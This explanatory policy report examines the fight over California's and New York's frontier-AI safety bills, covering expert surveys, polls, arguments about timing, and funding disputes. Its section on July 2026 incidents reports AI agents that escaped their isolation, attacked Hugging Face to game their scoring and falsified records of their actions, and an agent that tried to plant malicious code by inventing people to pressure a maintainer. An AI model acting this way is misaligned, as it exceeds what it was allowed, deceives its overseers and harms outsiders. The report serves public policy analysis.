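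Dietterich also complained that asking about extinction suggests to people that it is a real possibility. However, half the respondents got a question about everyday risks, such as misinformation and inequality, before any mention of extinction. Changes in wording also moved the median estimate only between 5% and 10%. But the share of respondents who gave at least a 10% chance ranged from 38% to 51%, so a writer can choose a figure that supports either "most AI researchers" or "a minority".

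The Forecasting Research Institute chose its experts, so its panel is not a random sample either. The institute also corrected its first report on the panel after readers found a mistake in how it had framed a question, according to the discussion under its *Introducing LEAP*. On the 50-death question, the superforecasters, whom the institute includes for their record of accuracy, were more worried than the experts, which counts against the suspicion that AI experts exaggerate the importance of their own subject.

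### The 2023 statement and the scientists who disagree

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Its hundreds of signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Ilya Sutskever, whom *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls the three most cited AI researchers in history.

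Hinton, Bengio and Sutskever, who signed the statement, had made their names by building the technology long before the Center existed. Their support shows that the view has spread beyond the advocacy movement, although a critic could say that the statement itself came from that movement, since the Center's lobbying arm went on to sponsor SB 1047. Signing also committed them to less than the statement's admirers sometimes imply, because it gave no probability, no date and no view on legislation.

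Some supporters of strict controls overstate the agreement. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a proposal to halt work on superhuman AI, refers to a "broad consensus in the field" that misaligned AI poses a significant threat of catastrophe. It then cites the 2023 statement and the finding that 38% of surveyed researchers gave at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome. Although that share is far too large for the view to be called fringe, it falls far short of a consensus.

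Official reviews have considered the same dangers. The January 2025 edition of the international report on AI safety, which Bengio led, covered AI-assisted biological and chemical attacks and loss of control over AI systems, along with many other concerns. Including a danger in such a review suggests that the contributors consider it a proper subject for governments, though not necessarily that they think it likely.

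Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, has for years dismissed the idea that AI threatens humanity's survival. All three won for the same line of research, so their disagreement is hard to attribute to ignorance on either side. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two Princeton computer scientists, argued in 2025 that AI is "normal technology", comparable to electricity or the internet. In their view, AI may change a great deal, but its effects depend largely on how people and institutions adopt it. They wanted policy to make society more resilient, and warned against drastic measures that assume superintelligence is coming. Their position is a stronger argument against SB 1047's ban on dangerous releases than against SB 53's disclosure rules.

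O'Donovan and colleagues think their survey supports Narayanan and Kapoor, because respondents worried mainly about how people use AI. But they also cite a survey by Bao and colleagues of 2,352 AI scientists in which the largest group, 41%, saw both high risks and high benefits. Karanam, who is critical of extinction narratives, writes that the language of existential risk has grown from a "niche, Silicon Valley ideology" into a more mainstream way of thinking about AI. A paper on the other side of the debate, *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026), also describes the question as having moved from the margins to the mainstream.

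### Allies outside the AI-safety movement

Some of that movement was visible during the fight over SB 1047. The blog Astral Codex Ten, which supported the bill, collected reactions from socialist magazines that one might have expected to side with critics such as Hanna. Nathan Robinson, the editor of Current Affairs, wrote that he had once thought most claims about AI's disruptive potential were hype. He changed his mind after using the tools, and now thought that rogue engineers might use AI to make viruses far worse than COVID.

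By 2026 the concern had reached organisations with no roots in AI safety. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) published a letter dated 16 September to the leaders of both parties in the Senate. The twenty signatories included all the groups that had sponsored the Californian bills, with Economic Security California Action represented by its national affiliate. Consumer Reports, Common Cause, Public Citizen, Public Knowledge, Issue One and the Institute for Family Studies also signed. More than half of the signatories work mainly on issues such as consumer protection, elections, children or corporate power.

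They wrote in the letter that the most advanced AI systems "present substantial catastrophic and plausibly existential risks to humanity", a claim that goes well beyond anything in SB 53. Their reasons were the summer's incidents involving groups of AI agents and the accounts of several whistleblowers. They asked Congress for binding government safety standards, mandatory independent audits, and freedom for the states to go further.

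An organisation may sign a joint letter because it supports one demand, and tolerate the rest. Groups that campaign for state consumer laws, for instance, had their own reasons to oppose preemption. But the sentence about existential risk is near the top of the letter, so all twenty signatories must have seen it. Teri Olle of Economic Security California Action welcomed SB 1047 in 2024 without mentioning catastrophe, but two years later her organisation's national affiliate signed a warning about human survival.

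The letter can't show that these groups held the same view when California passed its bills, and their stated reasons suggest that some of them came to it later. But it is good evidence against the claim that only a small movement is worried. Some critics answer that the movement's donors manufactured the wider concern, but these critics are disputing how the view spread and accept that it has spread.

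### Polls on the bills

At least eight polls measured support for SB 1047 between May and September 2024, all of them from groups that had taken a side on the bill. Support ranged from 28% to 80%.

In May, the Action Fund's poll, conducted by David Binder Research, found 77% of likely Californian voters in favour of the bill, rising to 82% once they had heard its core provisions. The Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute (AIPI), a think tank that wants more regulation and says it aims to shape public opinion as well as measure it, then ran several more polls. AIPI's *California Voters, Including Tech Workers, Strongly Support AI Regulation Bill SB1047* reported 59% in favour and 20% against in July, and its *Poll* reported 65% in favour and 25% against in early August.

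The California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed SB 1047, then promoted a survey with very different results. Of 1,005 likely voters surveyed from 9 to 12 August, 46% opposed the bill and 28% supported it. *California Statewide Survey regarding AI* (Rosenblatt, 2024) gives the full text of the questions. In September Economic Security Project Action, one of the bill's sponsors, responded with a national YouGov poll, announced in *New YouGov National Poll Shows 80% Support for SB 1047* (2024).

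Ball and Daniel Colson, the head of AIPI, wrote a poll together and surveyed 1,018 likely voters on 13 and 14 September. In AIPI's *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll*, 62% supported the bill, including majorities of Democrats, independents and Republicans, and 25% opposed it. The table compares what four sets of respondents heard before they answered. The wording of the July poll comes from AIPI (2024), and that of the YouGov poll from Economic Security Project Action's *Registered Voter Omnibus* (2024).

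| Poll | What respondents heard about the bill | Arguments against it | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIPI, July | Developers must test for safety and are liable for catastrophic harm if they took too few precautions | Supporters are "fear mongering"; red tape will drive companies away | 59% | 20% |
| Rosenblatt, August | A new state agency will decide how companies develop AI; "small startup companies" may pay tens of millions in fines | Companies will leave and take jobs with them | 28% | 46% |
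| Economic Security Project Action, September (national) | Companies must test powerful models and add "reasonable safeguards" if these could, for example, shut down the power grid | Not given in the announcement | 80% | Not given in the announcement |
| AIPI with Ball, September | Safety protocols, audits, a new state board and lawsuits by the Attorney General | It could harm open-source AI and concentrate power in the industry | 62% | 25% |

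Rosenblatt's question contained no argument for the bill and did not mention safety tests or catastrophic harm. Just before the question, respondents read that AI might bring California $400 billion in investment and up to 11 million jobs. The worst distortion concerned the fines, because the bill's $100 million threshold for training costs excluded small startups. Wiener told The American Prospect that the question described "a made-up bill no one is authoring". The Chamber replied that the question's wording came directly from the bill. It was right about the new regulator, which Wiener did not remove from the bill until three days after the survey ended.

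The Chamber's wording cut support by 34 points compared with the wording that Ball and Colson agreed on, turning a 37-point lead into an 18-point deficit. YouGov's question leaned the other way, asking voters about blackouts and biological weapons and then offering them "reasonable safeguards". Support was 18 points higher than in the joint poll, though part of that gap may reflect the different population, since YouGov polled the whole country.

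AIPI's own wording produced results closer to the joint poll's 62%, with 59% in July and 65% in early August. The July question even included opponents' accusation that the bill's supporters were fear mongering, a version of the charge that their view is fringe.

Support for the bill fell during the joint poll, from a 37-point lead to a 15-point one. After respondents read longer arguments from each side, 54% agreed more with supporters and 28% with opponents. After they heard which public figures were on each side, with Hinton, Bengio and Elon Musk for the bill and Nancy Pelosi and the mayor of San Francisco against it, the split was 48% to 33%. Most voters had probably never considered the bill before a pollster described it to them.

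Polls on who should regulate also differed because they asked different questions. Rosenblatt found that voters preferred federal to state policy by 51% to 25%. In the joint poll, 47% wanted California to take the lead if Congress did nothing, and 34% wanted to leave regulation to Washington. A voter can prefer federal policy and still want California to act if Congress doesn't. Bores told Transformer that a federal version of his own bill would be best, but that "the optimal version is one that exists."

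Transformer reports 84% support for New York's RAISE Act but doesn't name the pollster or give the question. Given the Californian experience, the figure deserves little weight on its own. It can't show that New Yorkers supported frontier regulation more than Californians did, because a more favorably worded question could account for the whole difference.

Polls from 2026 still show support for regulation. In Massachusetts, most voters supported the AI rules then before the legislature and wanted the state to act without waiting for others, according to GBH's *Most Mass voters support proposed AI regulations now up for debate* (2026). In May, the Tech Oversight Project commissioned a survey in the Californian district of Jay Obernolte, the Republican who later introduced the FRONTIER Act. Tech Oversight Project's *TOP-PPP POLL* (2026) reports that a majority opposed his efforts to "weaken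 AI catastrophic risk protection", along with his positions on chatbots and data centres. That phrasing comes from a group campaigning against him, and few voters would say they want weaker protection from catastrophe.

### Support for rules without belief in disaster

None of the polls on SB 1047 measured how many voters expected a catastrophe. Voters might support safety tests for other reasons, such as distrust of the industry. In David Binder Research's survey, 66% of voters did not trust technology companies to pay enough attention to safety. Olle attributed the YouGov result to the same distrust, saying the public "doesn't trust Big Tech to regulate themselves". According to Ball, some of the actors who backed the bill did not believe in catastrophic risk at all. In a 2025 statewide survey of Californians, the Carnegie Endowment found high levels of anxiety and uncertainty about AI's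 specific effects, but that anxiety may be about jobs or privacy rather than catastrophes such as a biological attack.

The British public's main worries about AI are largely different from the harms the bills address. When the Office for National Statistics asked people in 2023 how AI might harm their lives, they most often chose disinformation, use of their data without consent, and cybercrime. O'Donovan and colleagues offered AI researchers the same list and got the same top three. Of these, only cybercrime is close to the harms in the Californian and New York laws.

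When voters in the joint poll had to choose which concerned them more, 54% chose bad actors using AI and 31% chose the concentration of power in large technology companies. Concern about bad actors is closer to the first of the three beliefs, but the term could cover swindlers as well as terrorists.

When the Forecasting Research Institute asked the public in 2026, the median respondent gave a 35% chance that AI would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by 2050, well below the experts' 62%. A large part of the public therefore takes the possibility seriously but thinks it less likely than not. People can hold that view and still want rules, just as they support fire codes without expecting their own homes to burn. Even without any advocacy group's involvement, a legislator who consulted the expert panel would have heard a more worrying forecast than one who consulted voters.

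## Whether the danger was near enough to legislate for

Part of the fight over the frontier bills was about whether it was too early to legislate. A legislator can believe that AI might one day cause a catastrophe and still think a law is premature. Neither side set out a complete argument about timing, but each side's letters, press statements and essays contain the steps of one.

### The argument for acting early

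The sponsoring groups and the legislative authors argued roughly as follows:

1. AI could cause very large harm soon, perhaps with little warning.
2. Legislators need years to pass a law and bring it into force.
3. If they wait for proof that the danger is real, the proof may be a disaster.
4. They should therefore act before anyone has proved it.

The history of the bills supports the second premise. Wiener published his first outline in September 2023, and SB 53 took effect 28 months later. Bores sent his first draft to developers in August 2024, and New York's duties begin 29 months later, in January 2027. Illinois moved much faster, and its Senate passed SB 315 eight days after the announcement, but California and New York had already done the slow work.

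Supporters also argued that a legislature acting after a disaster would probably write a harsher and cruder law than SB 1047. On that view, even the companies had reason to prefer an early law.

Bores had another reason for haste, which does not depend on when a catastrophe might come. In his autumn 2025 opinion piece, *The RAISE Act can stop the AI industry's race to the bottom*, he described a company that spends six months on safety tests and loses customers to a rival that spends three. Next time it spends three months too, then two, then one. He said that AI companies were already cutting their testing time. If he is right, safety practice gets worse every year without a legal minimum, even if the catastrophe is decades off. But this is a better argument for a minimum standard than for a disclosure rule like SB 53's, under which a company may publish a framework that promises very little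 testing.

### The argument for waiting

The critics' argument has a similar shape:

1. The evidence that AI models can cause a catastrophe is thin.
2. Early rules rest on guesses, and legislators find it hard to correct them later.
3. Nothing shows that the matter is urgent.
4. Legislators should therefore wait for better evidence and then write a better law.

During the debate over SB 1047, Ball called the bill "simply premature" in Hyperdimensional's *The Timing of AI Regulation* and compared drafting such rules to "stabbing in the dark". He wanted legislators to wait until someone had demonstrated the potential for catastrophe more clearly, so that they could target the most likely risks. He added that he would not necessarily be shocked if such a demonstration came soon. His view of how soon dangerous models might arrive was therefore closer to the sponsoring groups' view than it seemed,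 but they disagreed about whether clear evidence would come early enough to pass a law before a disaster.

The trade associations cared more about cost. In *Opposing Assembly Bill A. 6453 / S. 6953 (RAISE Act)*, Chamber of Progress and eight other signatories (2025) told New York's legislative leaders in May that the bill was premature because its supporters had not shown that its benefits would exceed the costs of compliance and lost innovation. They also warned that technical progress might make its fixed documentation criteria outdated. After the bill passed, Chamber of Progress wrote to Hochul that the bill lacked "any demonstrated urgency to act at this scale today", Transformer reported.

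The signatories called the bill's benefits speculative and its harms "all too real", a phrase that had appeared earlier in Chamber of Progress' *Tech Coalition Urges Newsom to Veto AI Bill*. But an uncertain benefit can outweigh a certain cost. A law that cost developers $10 million a year would pay for itself if it cut the yearly chance of a $1 billion disaster by one percentage point. The two sides disagree about the size of that reduction, which nobody can measure well.

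The history of the computing threshold gives some support to the worry that legislation would lock in mistakes. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), the final report of Newsom's working group, described two changes in the months after the veto. Developers had begun to improve models by using more computing power on each answer as well as in training, and DeepSeek's R1 model showed that a given level of performance now took less computing to build. Training computation had therefore become a worse guide to what a model could do, but SB 53 and the final RAISE Act still kept the threshold of 10^26 operations.

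But state legislatures can correct such mistakes fairly easily, so passing a rule early is riskier for Congress than for a state legislature. ARI, which wants stricter rules than SB 53's, points out that California and many other states pass hundreds of bills a year, whereas Congress can take years to update a law even when most people agree that it should.

### What supporters said about time

The sponsoring groups and legislative authors talked about urgency a good deal, but the statements below contain no dates or probabilities.

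| Speaker | When | What they said about time | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calvin, for the Action Fund | September 2024 | Catastrophic threats "may materialize quickly" | Senator Scott Wiener's office |
| Gandhi, for Encode | September 2024 | AI "may soon" cause catastrophic harm in the wrong hands | Senator Scott Wiener's office |
| Wiener | September 2024 | California should act "before a catastrophe occurs" | Senator Scott Wiener's office |
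| Bores | Autumn 2025 | The dangers "are playing out today" | Bores |

Statements like these are hard to prove wrong. Calvin wrote only "may", so five years without an incident would not contradict him. The closest thing to a dated forecast came from a company, Anthropic, which suggested in August 2024 that serious misuse might be possible in as little as one to three years.

Gounardes and Bores made a different claim, that time to pass effective laws was running out. *Sen. Gounardes and AM Bores* (2025), from Senator Andrew Gounardes's office, refers in its background note to a "growing consensus among experts" that the policy window "may close soon". As evidence, it quotes one sentence from the Californian working group, which made the much weaker claim that the opportunity "may not remain open indefinitely". The working group had also stressed how far experts disagreed.

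None of the bills relied on a predicted date for a catastrophe. Their dates are compliance deadlines, and the New York State Legislature attached a conditional finding to the final RAISE Act: reports let the government keep watch "in the event that" models develop abilities that threaten the public. In July 2025, Wiener even accepted a version of SB 53 whose audits would not have begun until 2030, too late to be of much use to someone certain of a catastrophe before then.

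### The working group's middle position

Bommasani and colleagues started from what the international report on AI safety calls the "evidence dilemma". Precautions based on limited evidence may prove useless, but waiting for stronger evidence may leave society unprepared if AI's abilities improve suddenly. Some of the experts whose work they reviewed thought that AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control were decades away, while others thought that society-wide harm could come within months.

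The working group proposed making evidence-gathering one of the law's purposes. It recommended disclosures, incident reports, whistleblower protections and access to models for outside researchers, which would give legislators evidence beyond the arguments of interested parties.

The group argued that evidence of danger can include more than past harm, since people can predict that a nuclear weapon would do great damage without seeing one explode. It also cited the histories of tobacco and the internet. In the 1950s researchers produced strong evidence that smoking causes lung cancer, and tobacco companies confirmed the harm in their own studies, but the first American rule came in 1966 and required only a one-line warning on the packet. The internet's designers built it for a small community of people who trusted one another. In 1988 a student's self-copying program got into 5–10% of all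 connected machines within a day, and many of the underlying weaknesses remained after the scandal because so much already depended on the original design.

These comparisons deserve some caution because the early warnings proved right in all three of the group's long cases, the third being energy companies' research on climate change. Cases selected this way cannot show how often such warnings are false alarms. The internet example also helps the critics, because if early choices are hard to undo, a bad early law would be too.

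To allow for stronger rules later, the group advised lawmakers to build in ways to change thresholds, or even replace the measure they rely on, and to use incident reports to find gaps where officials might need new powers. The group did not specify in its eight principles what finding should trigger stronger rules, which leaves that decision to legislators.

This partly meets both arguments. Supporters get a law before a disaster, while critics get light duties and a way to produce the evidence that Ball wanted to wait for. Waiting alone might not have produced that evidence, because the companies hold most of it. But disclosure does little good if a catastrophe happens before anyone acts on what is disclosed. The group itself thought that "transparency alone is insufficient" and wanted independent checks on what companies reported. SB 53 no longer included such checks after Wiener removed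 its audits.

### What developers found in 2025

Evidence of dangerous capabilities began to accumulate soon after the veto. Bommasani and colleagues collected the companies' own findings:

- In February 2025 OpenAI rated its risk as medium in three areas: weapons of mass destruction, cybersecurity, and models acting without human oversight.
- In the same month Anthropic saw a "substantial probability" that its next model would need stricter safeguards, which it reserved for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training to obtain such weapons.
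- In April OpenAI reported that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats.
- In May Anthropic added the stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model needed them.
- Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed an early-warning threshold for helping with major cyberattacks.

Anthropic took its precautions nine months after estimating that the danger was one to three years away. This does not quite confirm the estimate, because Anthropic had been unable to rule out the danger but had not found it. Companies also have mixed motives for announcing such precautions, since calling a model dangerous makes it sound powerful. But safeguards cost money and annoy customers, and three competitors reported movement in the same direction.

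A model's score on a written biology test may be poor evidence of how much it could help someone in a laboratory. Bores mentioned MIT students with no scientific background who, in under an hour, had used chatbots to identify viruses capable of causing a pandemic. Making a virus is much harder than identifying one, and the working group's question of marginal risk also applies, since the students might have found some of this with a search engine.

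The evidence on hacking is more direct. In 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview a set of expert-level hacking challenges. No model had completed challenges of that level before April 2025. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that this one succeeded 73% of the time. In 3 of 10 attempts it also completed all 32 steps of taking over a simulated company network, which would take a person about 20 hours. The simulated network had no staff defending it, as a real one would. Still, models improved quickly, going from no successes on expert-level challenges to this rate in less time than California needed to get from SB 1047 to SB 53.

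The critics' first premise therefore got weaker between 2024 and 2026. Ball's position allowed for this, but Chamber of Progress's did not. When Chamber of Progress told Hochul that nobody had demonstrated any urgency, the largest developers had already published the findings above. The group could still have argued instead that the RAISE Act was the wrong response to those findings.

### The incidents of July 2026

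The idea of AI systems attacking outsiders on their own initiative came mostly from theory and laboratory demonstrations until 2026, when two incidents occurred in the same month.

In the first, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skill broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Two researchers from METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, and one from Redwood Research investigated at OpenAI's offices. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation had found a way to exchange messages, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack. Many had mistakenly been given impossible tasks. They looked for ways to fool the automated scoring, and sought private Hugging Face data that might show how the scoring worked. The agents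 recognised that the attack was outside their assignment and joined in anyway.

The investigators took no payment from OpenAI beyond free use of its models, but they had only six days on site and had to delegate much of the reading to AI tools they called "often-unreliable". None of the seven questions they had agreed on with OpenAI covered the extent of the damage.

AISI discovered the second incident on 28 July, in its own hacking tests, for which it had given the models internet access and switched off some of the developers' safeguards. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 test runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 carried out 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol the other two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented people to put pressure on the project's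 maintainer, who refused the code. AISI found no resulting harm, but wrote that the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases. AISI could not tell how far the agent believed it was still in an exercise.

Anthropic has described four more incidents in hacking tests, and found no others as bad when it searched its records. Its models were told that they were in a simulation, but an outside partner's faulty set-up had connected them to the open internet. Because the models had been told their targets were imaginary, these incidents are weaker evidence that they would be willing to attack real ones.

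The next table applies the bills' wording to the two July incidents. SB 53 was in force by then. The column for SB 1047 and the June 2025 version of the RAISE Act is hypothetical, because SB 1047 never became law and the RAISE Act was amended before its duties began.

| Incident | A catastrophe under SB 53? | Reportable under SB 53? | Reportable under SB 1047 or the June 2025 RAISE Act? |
|---|---|---|---|
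| Hugging Face break-in | No sign of deaths, injuries or $1 billion in damage | Arguably, as deception of the developer | Probably, if it demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm |
| AISI's tests | No; AISI found no resulting harm | Probably not | Arguably, once the developer knew of it |

The Hugging Face case arguably falls under SB 53 because the agents falsified some records of their own actions. Wijk and colleagues found false entries in about 7% of the transcripts they examined, though all were small and meant to deceive the scoring software, not people. The law's exception for tests designed to provoke deception would probably not apply, because this test was designed to measure hacking. The Attorney General would still have to show that the episode materially raised the risk of a catastrophe. In AISI's case, the agent deceived a stranger instead of its developer, and nobody was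 hurt.

Both incidents show that agents can do, without instructions, the kind of thing that critics of SB 1047 had called science fiction, though neither shows that a catastrophe was close. Both happened during testing, before or apart from any sale to the public. AISI concluded that harm may come from agents working inside AI companies and research bodies as well as from customers who misuse a product. That strengthens the case for SB 53's rules on internal use, which had looked like the hardest part of the law to justify to a sceptic.

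### Forecasts in late 2026

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published a scenario called AI 2027 in which AI takes over AI research in 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, published in February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo calculated that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, a figure they later raised to about 75%. By November the group had revised its timelines. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expected AI that could replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slowed down. They put the chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028 at between 35% and 65%.

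Their main evidence was METR's estimate that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as in the past, and that AI accounted for most of the acceleration. From this they worked out that AI had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even under their most aggressive model, the chance of a speed-up that large by November had been under 4%. They then extended several trends, most of which reached the milestone between mid-2027 and mid-2028.

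The group wrote quickly and warned that the modelling might contain errors, though it thought they were unlikely to change the main conclusions. METR's own range for Anthropic's speed was 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate, which is wide for a number the argument depends on so heavily. The model was badly wrong in August and could be wrong again, in either direction.

Benjamin Todd, who has written about AI timelines for 80,000 Hours, found in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) that over 18 months, superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts had underestimated it less, and company leaders had slightly overestimated it. In a December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher expected AI to solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. OpenAI announced an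 AI solution to one in September 2026. Todd had given that a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027.

This record weakens the case for opposing the bills on the grounds that powerful AI was far away. A legislator who followed the median expert in 2024 would have expected AI's capabilities to advance much more slowly than they did. But Todd also notes that most forecasters, himself included, were right to expect no large effects on economic output or employment by now.

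### From faster progress to a case for these laws

Faster AI progress strengthens the supporters' argument because it shortens the time between the first clear warning and the arrival of a dangerous model, while legislatures take about as long as before. If a law takes more than two years and models can go from failing at hacking to often succeeding within one year, a state that waits for the warning may finish too late.

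This does not show that a catastrophe was near. For a capable model to cause one, someone must misuse it or it must act badly on its own, the attempt must get past the people and systems in its way, and the damage must be large enough. The July incidents met the first of these conditions. In AISI's case, a careful volunteer was enough to stop the worst attempt. Defenders can use better AI too. The forecasts for 2027 are also about what AI will be able to do. Lifland and colleagues think such systems would be extremely dangerous because companies do not yet know how to make them safe, but the speed of progress cannot establish that.

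These laws would not necessarily prevent a catastrophe either. SB 53 had been in force for six months when the agents attacked Hugging Face. ARI complains that the law does not require a company to reduce a substantial catastrophic risk it finds in a model already in use, and does not give officials emergency powers. The company would have to reduce the risk only if it had promised to in its own framework. SB 1047 would have required more, including a working way to shut models down, but it exempted testing from the risk assessment required before other uses, and the Hugging Face attack began in a test.

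The forecasts may be a bigger problem for the laws than for their critics, because the laws could come too late. If AI takes over AI research in 2027, New York's rules will have only just come into force, and Illinois will not require its first audits until the following year.

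## Funding, conflicts of interest and charges of hidden influence

The claim that the sponsoring groups served undisclosed funders or their own interests combines three accusations, and each needs different evidence. If the same few donors paid for most of the groups, grant records should show it. If people in the groups stood to make money from a bill, they must have had a stake in a business it would help. If a rival company secretly directed the groups, there should be evidence of payments or instructions from it. Proving one accusation would not prove the others, since a foundation can fund a group for years without anyone at either making a profit.

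### Donors

The best-documented donor is Open Philanthropy, a foundation now called Coefficient Giving. Most of its money comes from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. In October 2023, a month after Wiener published his intent bill, Politico reported in *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. The money went through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that the foundation had effectively created in 2022. Three senators who worked with the majority leader on AI legislation each had a Horizon fellow advising on AI or biosecurity.

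Open Philanthropy had also given large sums to the research institutes that Congress consults. The table lists those grants alongside Open Philanthropy's grants to the Center for AI Safety, including a later total reported by Pirate Wires (2024).

| Recipient | Amount | When | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Safety | $5.2 million | Late 2022 | Politico |
| Center for AI Safety, all grants | About $10 million | By July 2024 | Pirate Wires |
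| First Horizon fellows | Nearly $3 million | 2022 | Politico |
| Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Georgetown University | $55 million, then $42 million | Before its 2019 launch, then 2021 | Politico |
| RAND, a think tank | $5.5 million for AI risk, $10 million for biosecurity | April and May 2023 | Politico |
| OpenAI | $30 million | 2017 | Politico |

Of these recipients, only the Center for AI Safety has a direct connection with a sponsoring group. The Center, a charity, created the Action Fund, the separate organisation that sponsored SB 1047, as its lobbying arm. Open Philanthropy's grants went to the Center rather than the Action Fund, but the Center probably could not have created the Action Fund without its own donors. Open Philanthropy therefore had an indirect financial link with one of the three groups behind the bill.

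That link is not evidence about the other groups. Economic Security California Action and Encode both began with other causes. The Secure AI Project is closer to effective altruism through Beckstead, a founder, but his former job is not evidence of a grant. American law generally lets advocacy groups keep their donors' names private, so outsiders tend to learn of a donation only when the giver or the recipient announces it. Critics are right that the public cannot see all the money, though this is also true of many industry-funded groups.

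Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, told Politico she feared that a focus on existential danger would distract legislators from bias, misinformation and privacy. She also thought a licensing system for advanced AI would entrench the leading companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic. Open Philanthropy had ties to both. It had given OpenAI a grant, Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic in 2021, and Luke Muehlhauser, who ran the foundation's work on AI policy, sat on Anthropic's board. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog, also told Politico that fellows should not draft laws that might benefit their backers.

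Mike Levine, the foundation's spokesman, called the idea that its funders or grantees were after money "misguided". He said that Muehlhauser had no financial interest in Anthropic and that the foundation had played no active part in choosing or placing the fellows. Moskovitz promised to put any returns from Anthropic back into philanthropy. Levine also argued that rules for frontier models would give smaller companies an advantage by burdening the richest ones, but many of the experts Politico consulted disagreed.

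The state bills offer a partial test of that dispute. None of the three required a licence, and all of them exempted smaller developers through thresholds for computing, cost or revenue. A very rich company can still absorb the cost of compliance more easily than one just above the threshold. But the sponsoring groups also clashed with Anthropic, which makes it less likely that they were trying to help the company. Anthropic spent the summer of 2024 getting Wiener to weaken their bill, and Encode's Calvin publicly attacked the text that Anthropic drafted for Congress in 2026.

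In November 2025 David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was advising President Trump on AI, said that Americans distrusted AI because a "Doomer Industrial Complex" of effective-altruist billionaires had paid for propaganda against it. He relied on Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who has spent years mapping organisations concerned with existential risk from AI. Roytburg (2025) reports in *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* that Weiss-Blatt counts hundreds of these organisations and traces much of their money to a small circle of donors, including Moskovitz, the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, the cryptocurrency developer Vitalik Buterin and Sam Bankman-Fried, the convicted founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. By her count, the donors have put more than $1 billion into studying or reducing existential risk, with Open Philanthropy giving far more than any other. She calls the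 result a top-down movement with inflated numbers.

Weiss-Blatt's map is decent evidence that the field depends on a few donors. The billion dollars she counts includes funding for technical research on making AI systems safe, some of it inside AI companies, so it should not be read as a lobbying budget. The Action Fund spent about $2.4 million in total in 2024. A common donor also does not show that hundreds of university laboratories, nonprofits and blogs coordinate their work. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that the reality was "more fragmented and less sinister" than the map suggests.

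As evidence, Sacks cited polls in which 83% of respondents in China, but only 39% in the United States, thought that AI's benefits outweighed its harms. The two countries differ in so many other ways, including who controls the press, that the gap shows very little about the influence of American donors. Adelstein also pointed out that most people worry about cheating, bias and lost jobs, not the risks the billionaires talk about. A billion-dollar propaganda campaign about rogue AI would therefore have been largely ineffective. Open Philanthropy told Roytburg that it expected AI to speed up science and economic growth, and that leaders across the political spectrum shared its concern about the risks.

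Shared donors or members make agreement among organisations weaker evidence, but have no bearing on whether the organisations are right. A legislator who gets letters from ten organisations with the same main donor should not count them as ten independent opinions, and should treat letters from trade associations with overlapping members the same way.

### Gray Swan

The most specific accusation of private gain concerns Dan Hendrycks. While directing the Center for AI Safety, he co-founded Gray Swan, a company that sells tools for checking whether AI systems are safe. Hendrycks testified for SB 1047 on 2 July 2024. Gray Swan launched publicly on 16 July, when the bill already required developers to hire outside auditors every year. Three days later, Pirate Wires reported the connection and said that Gray Swan seemed well placed to supply the kind of data the audits would need, which could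 be a significant conflict of interest. Hendrycks soon gave up his stake.

Pirate Wires was right to raise the matter. Someone who asks a legislature to make companies buy a service while owning part of a business that might sell it has a conflict of interest, whatever their motive. They should deal with that conflict before giving evidence rather than after a magazine finds out.

Whether the conflict affected the bill is much less clear. The Future of Life Institute and the Senate Judiciary Committee's staff had suggested audits too. The market for audits would also have been small at first, because the bill covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Gray Swan might have gained more if other states and countries had followed California, but that prospect was distant and uncertain. To show that the stake influenced the bill, critics would need a draft or a letter in which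 Hendrycks pushed for a provision that suited Gray Swan and that others did not want.

Once he divested, he no longer stood to profit from the company if the bill passed. He kept supporting the bill, which is evidence that money was not his main reason. But he had held the stake while campaigning, and his co-founders' interests were unchanged. Divestment also doesn't address a wider interest that many AI-safety organisations share. New regulation creates jobs, contracts and influence for people with their expertise, and a group may come to value those things even if none of its members own shares. Ball had raised a version of this concern about the proposed state regulator, which Wiener removed from the bill in August.

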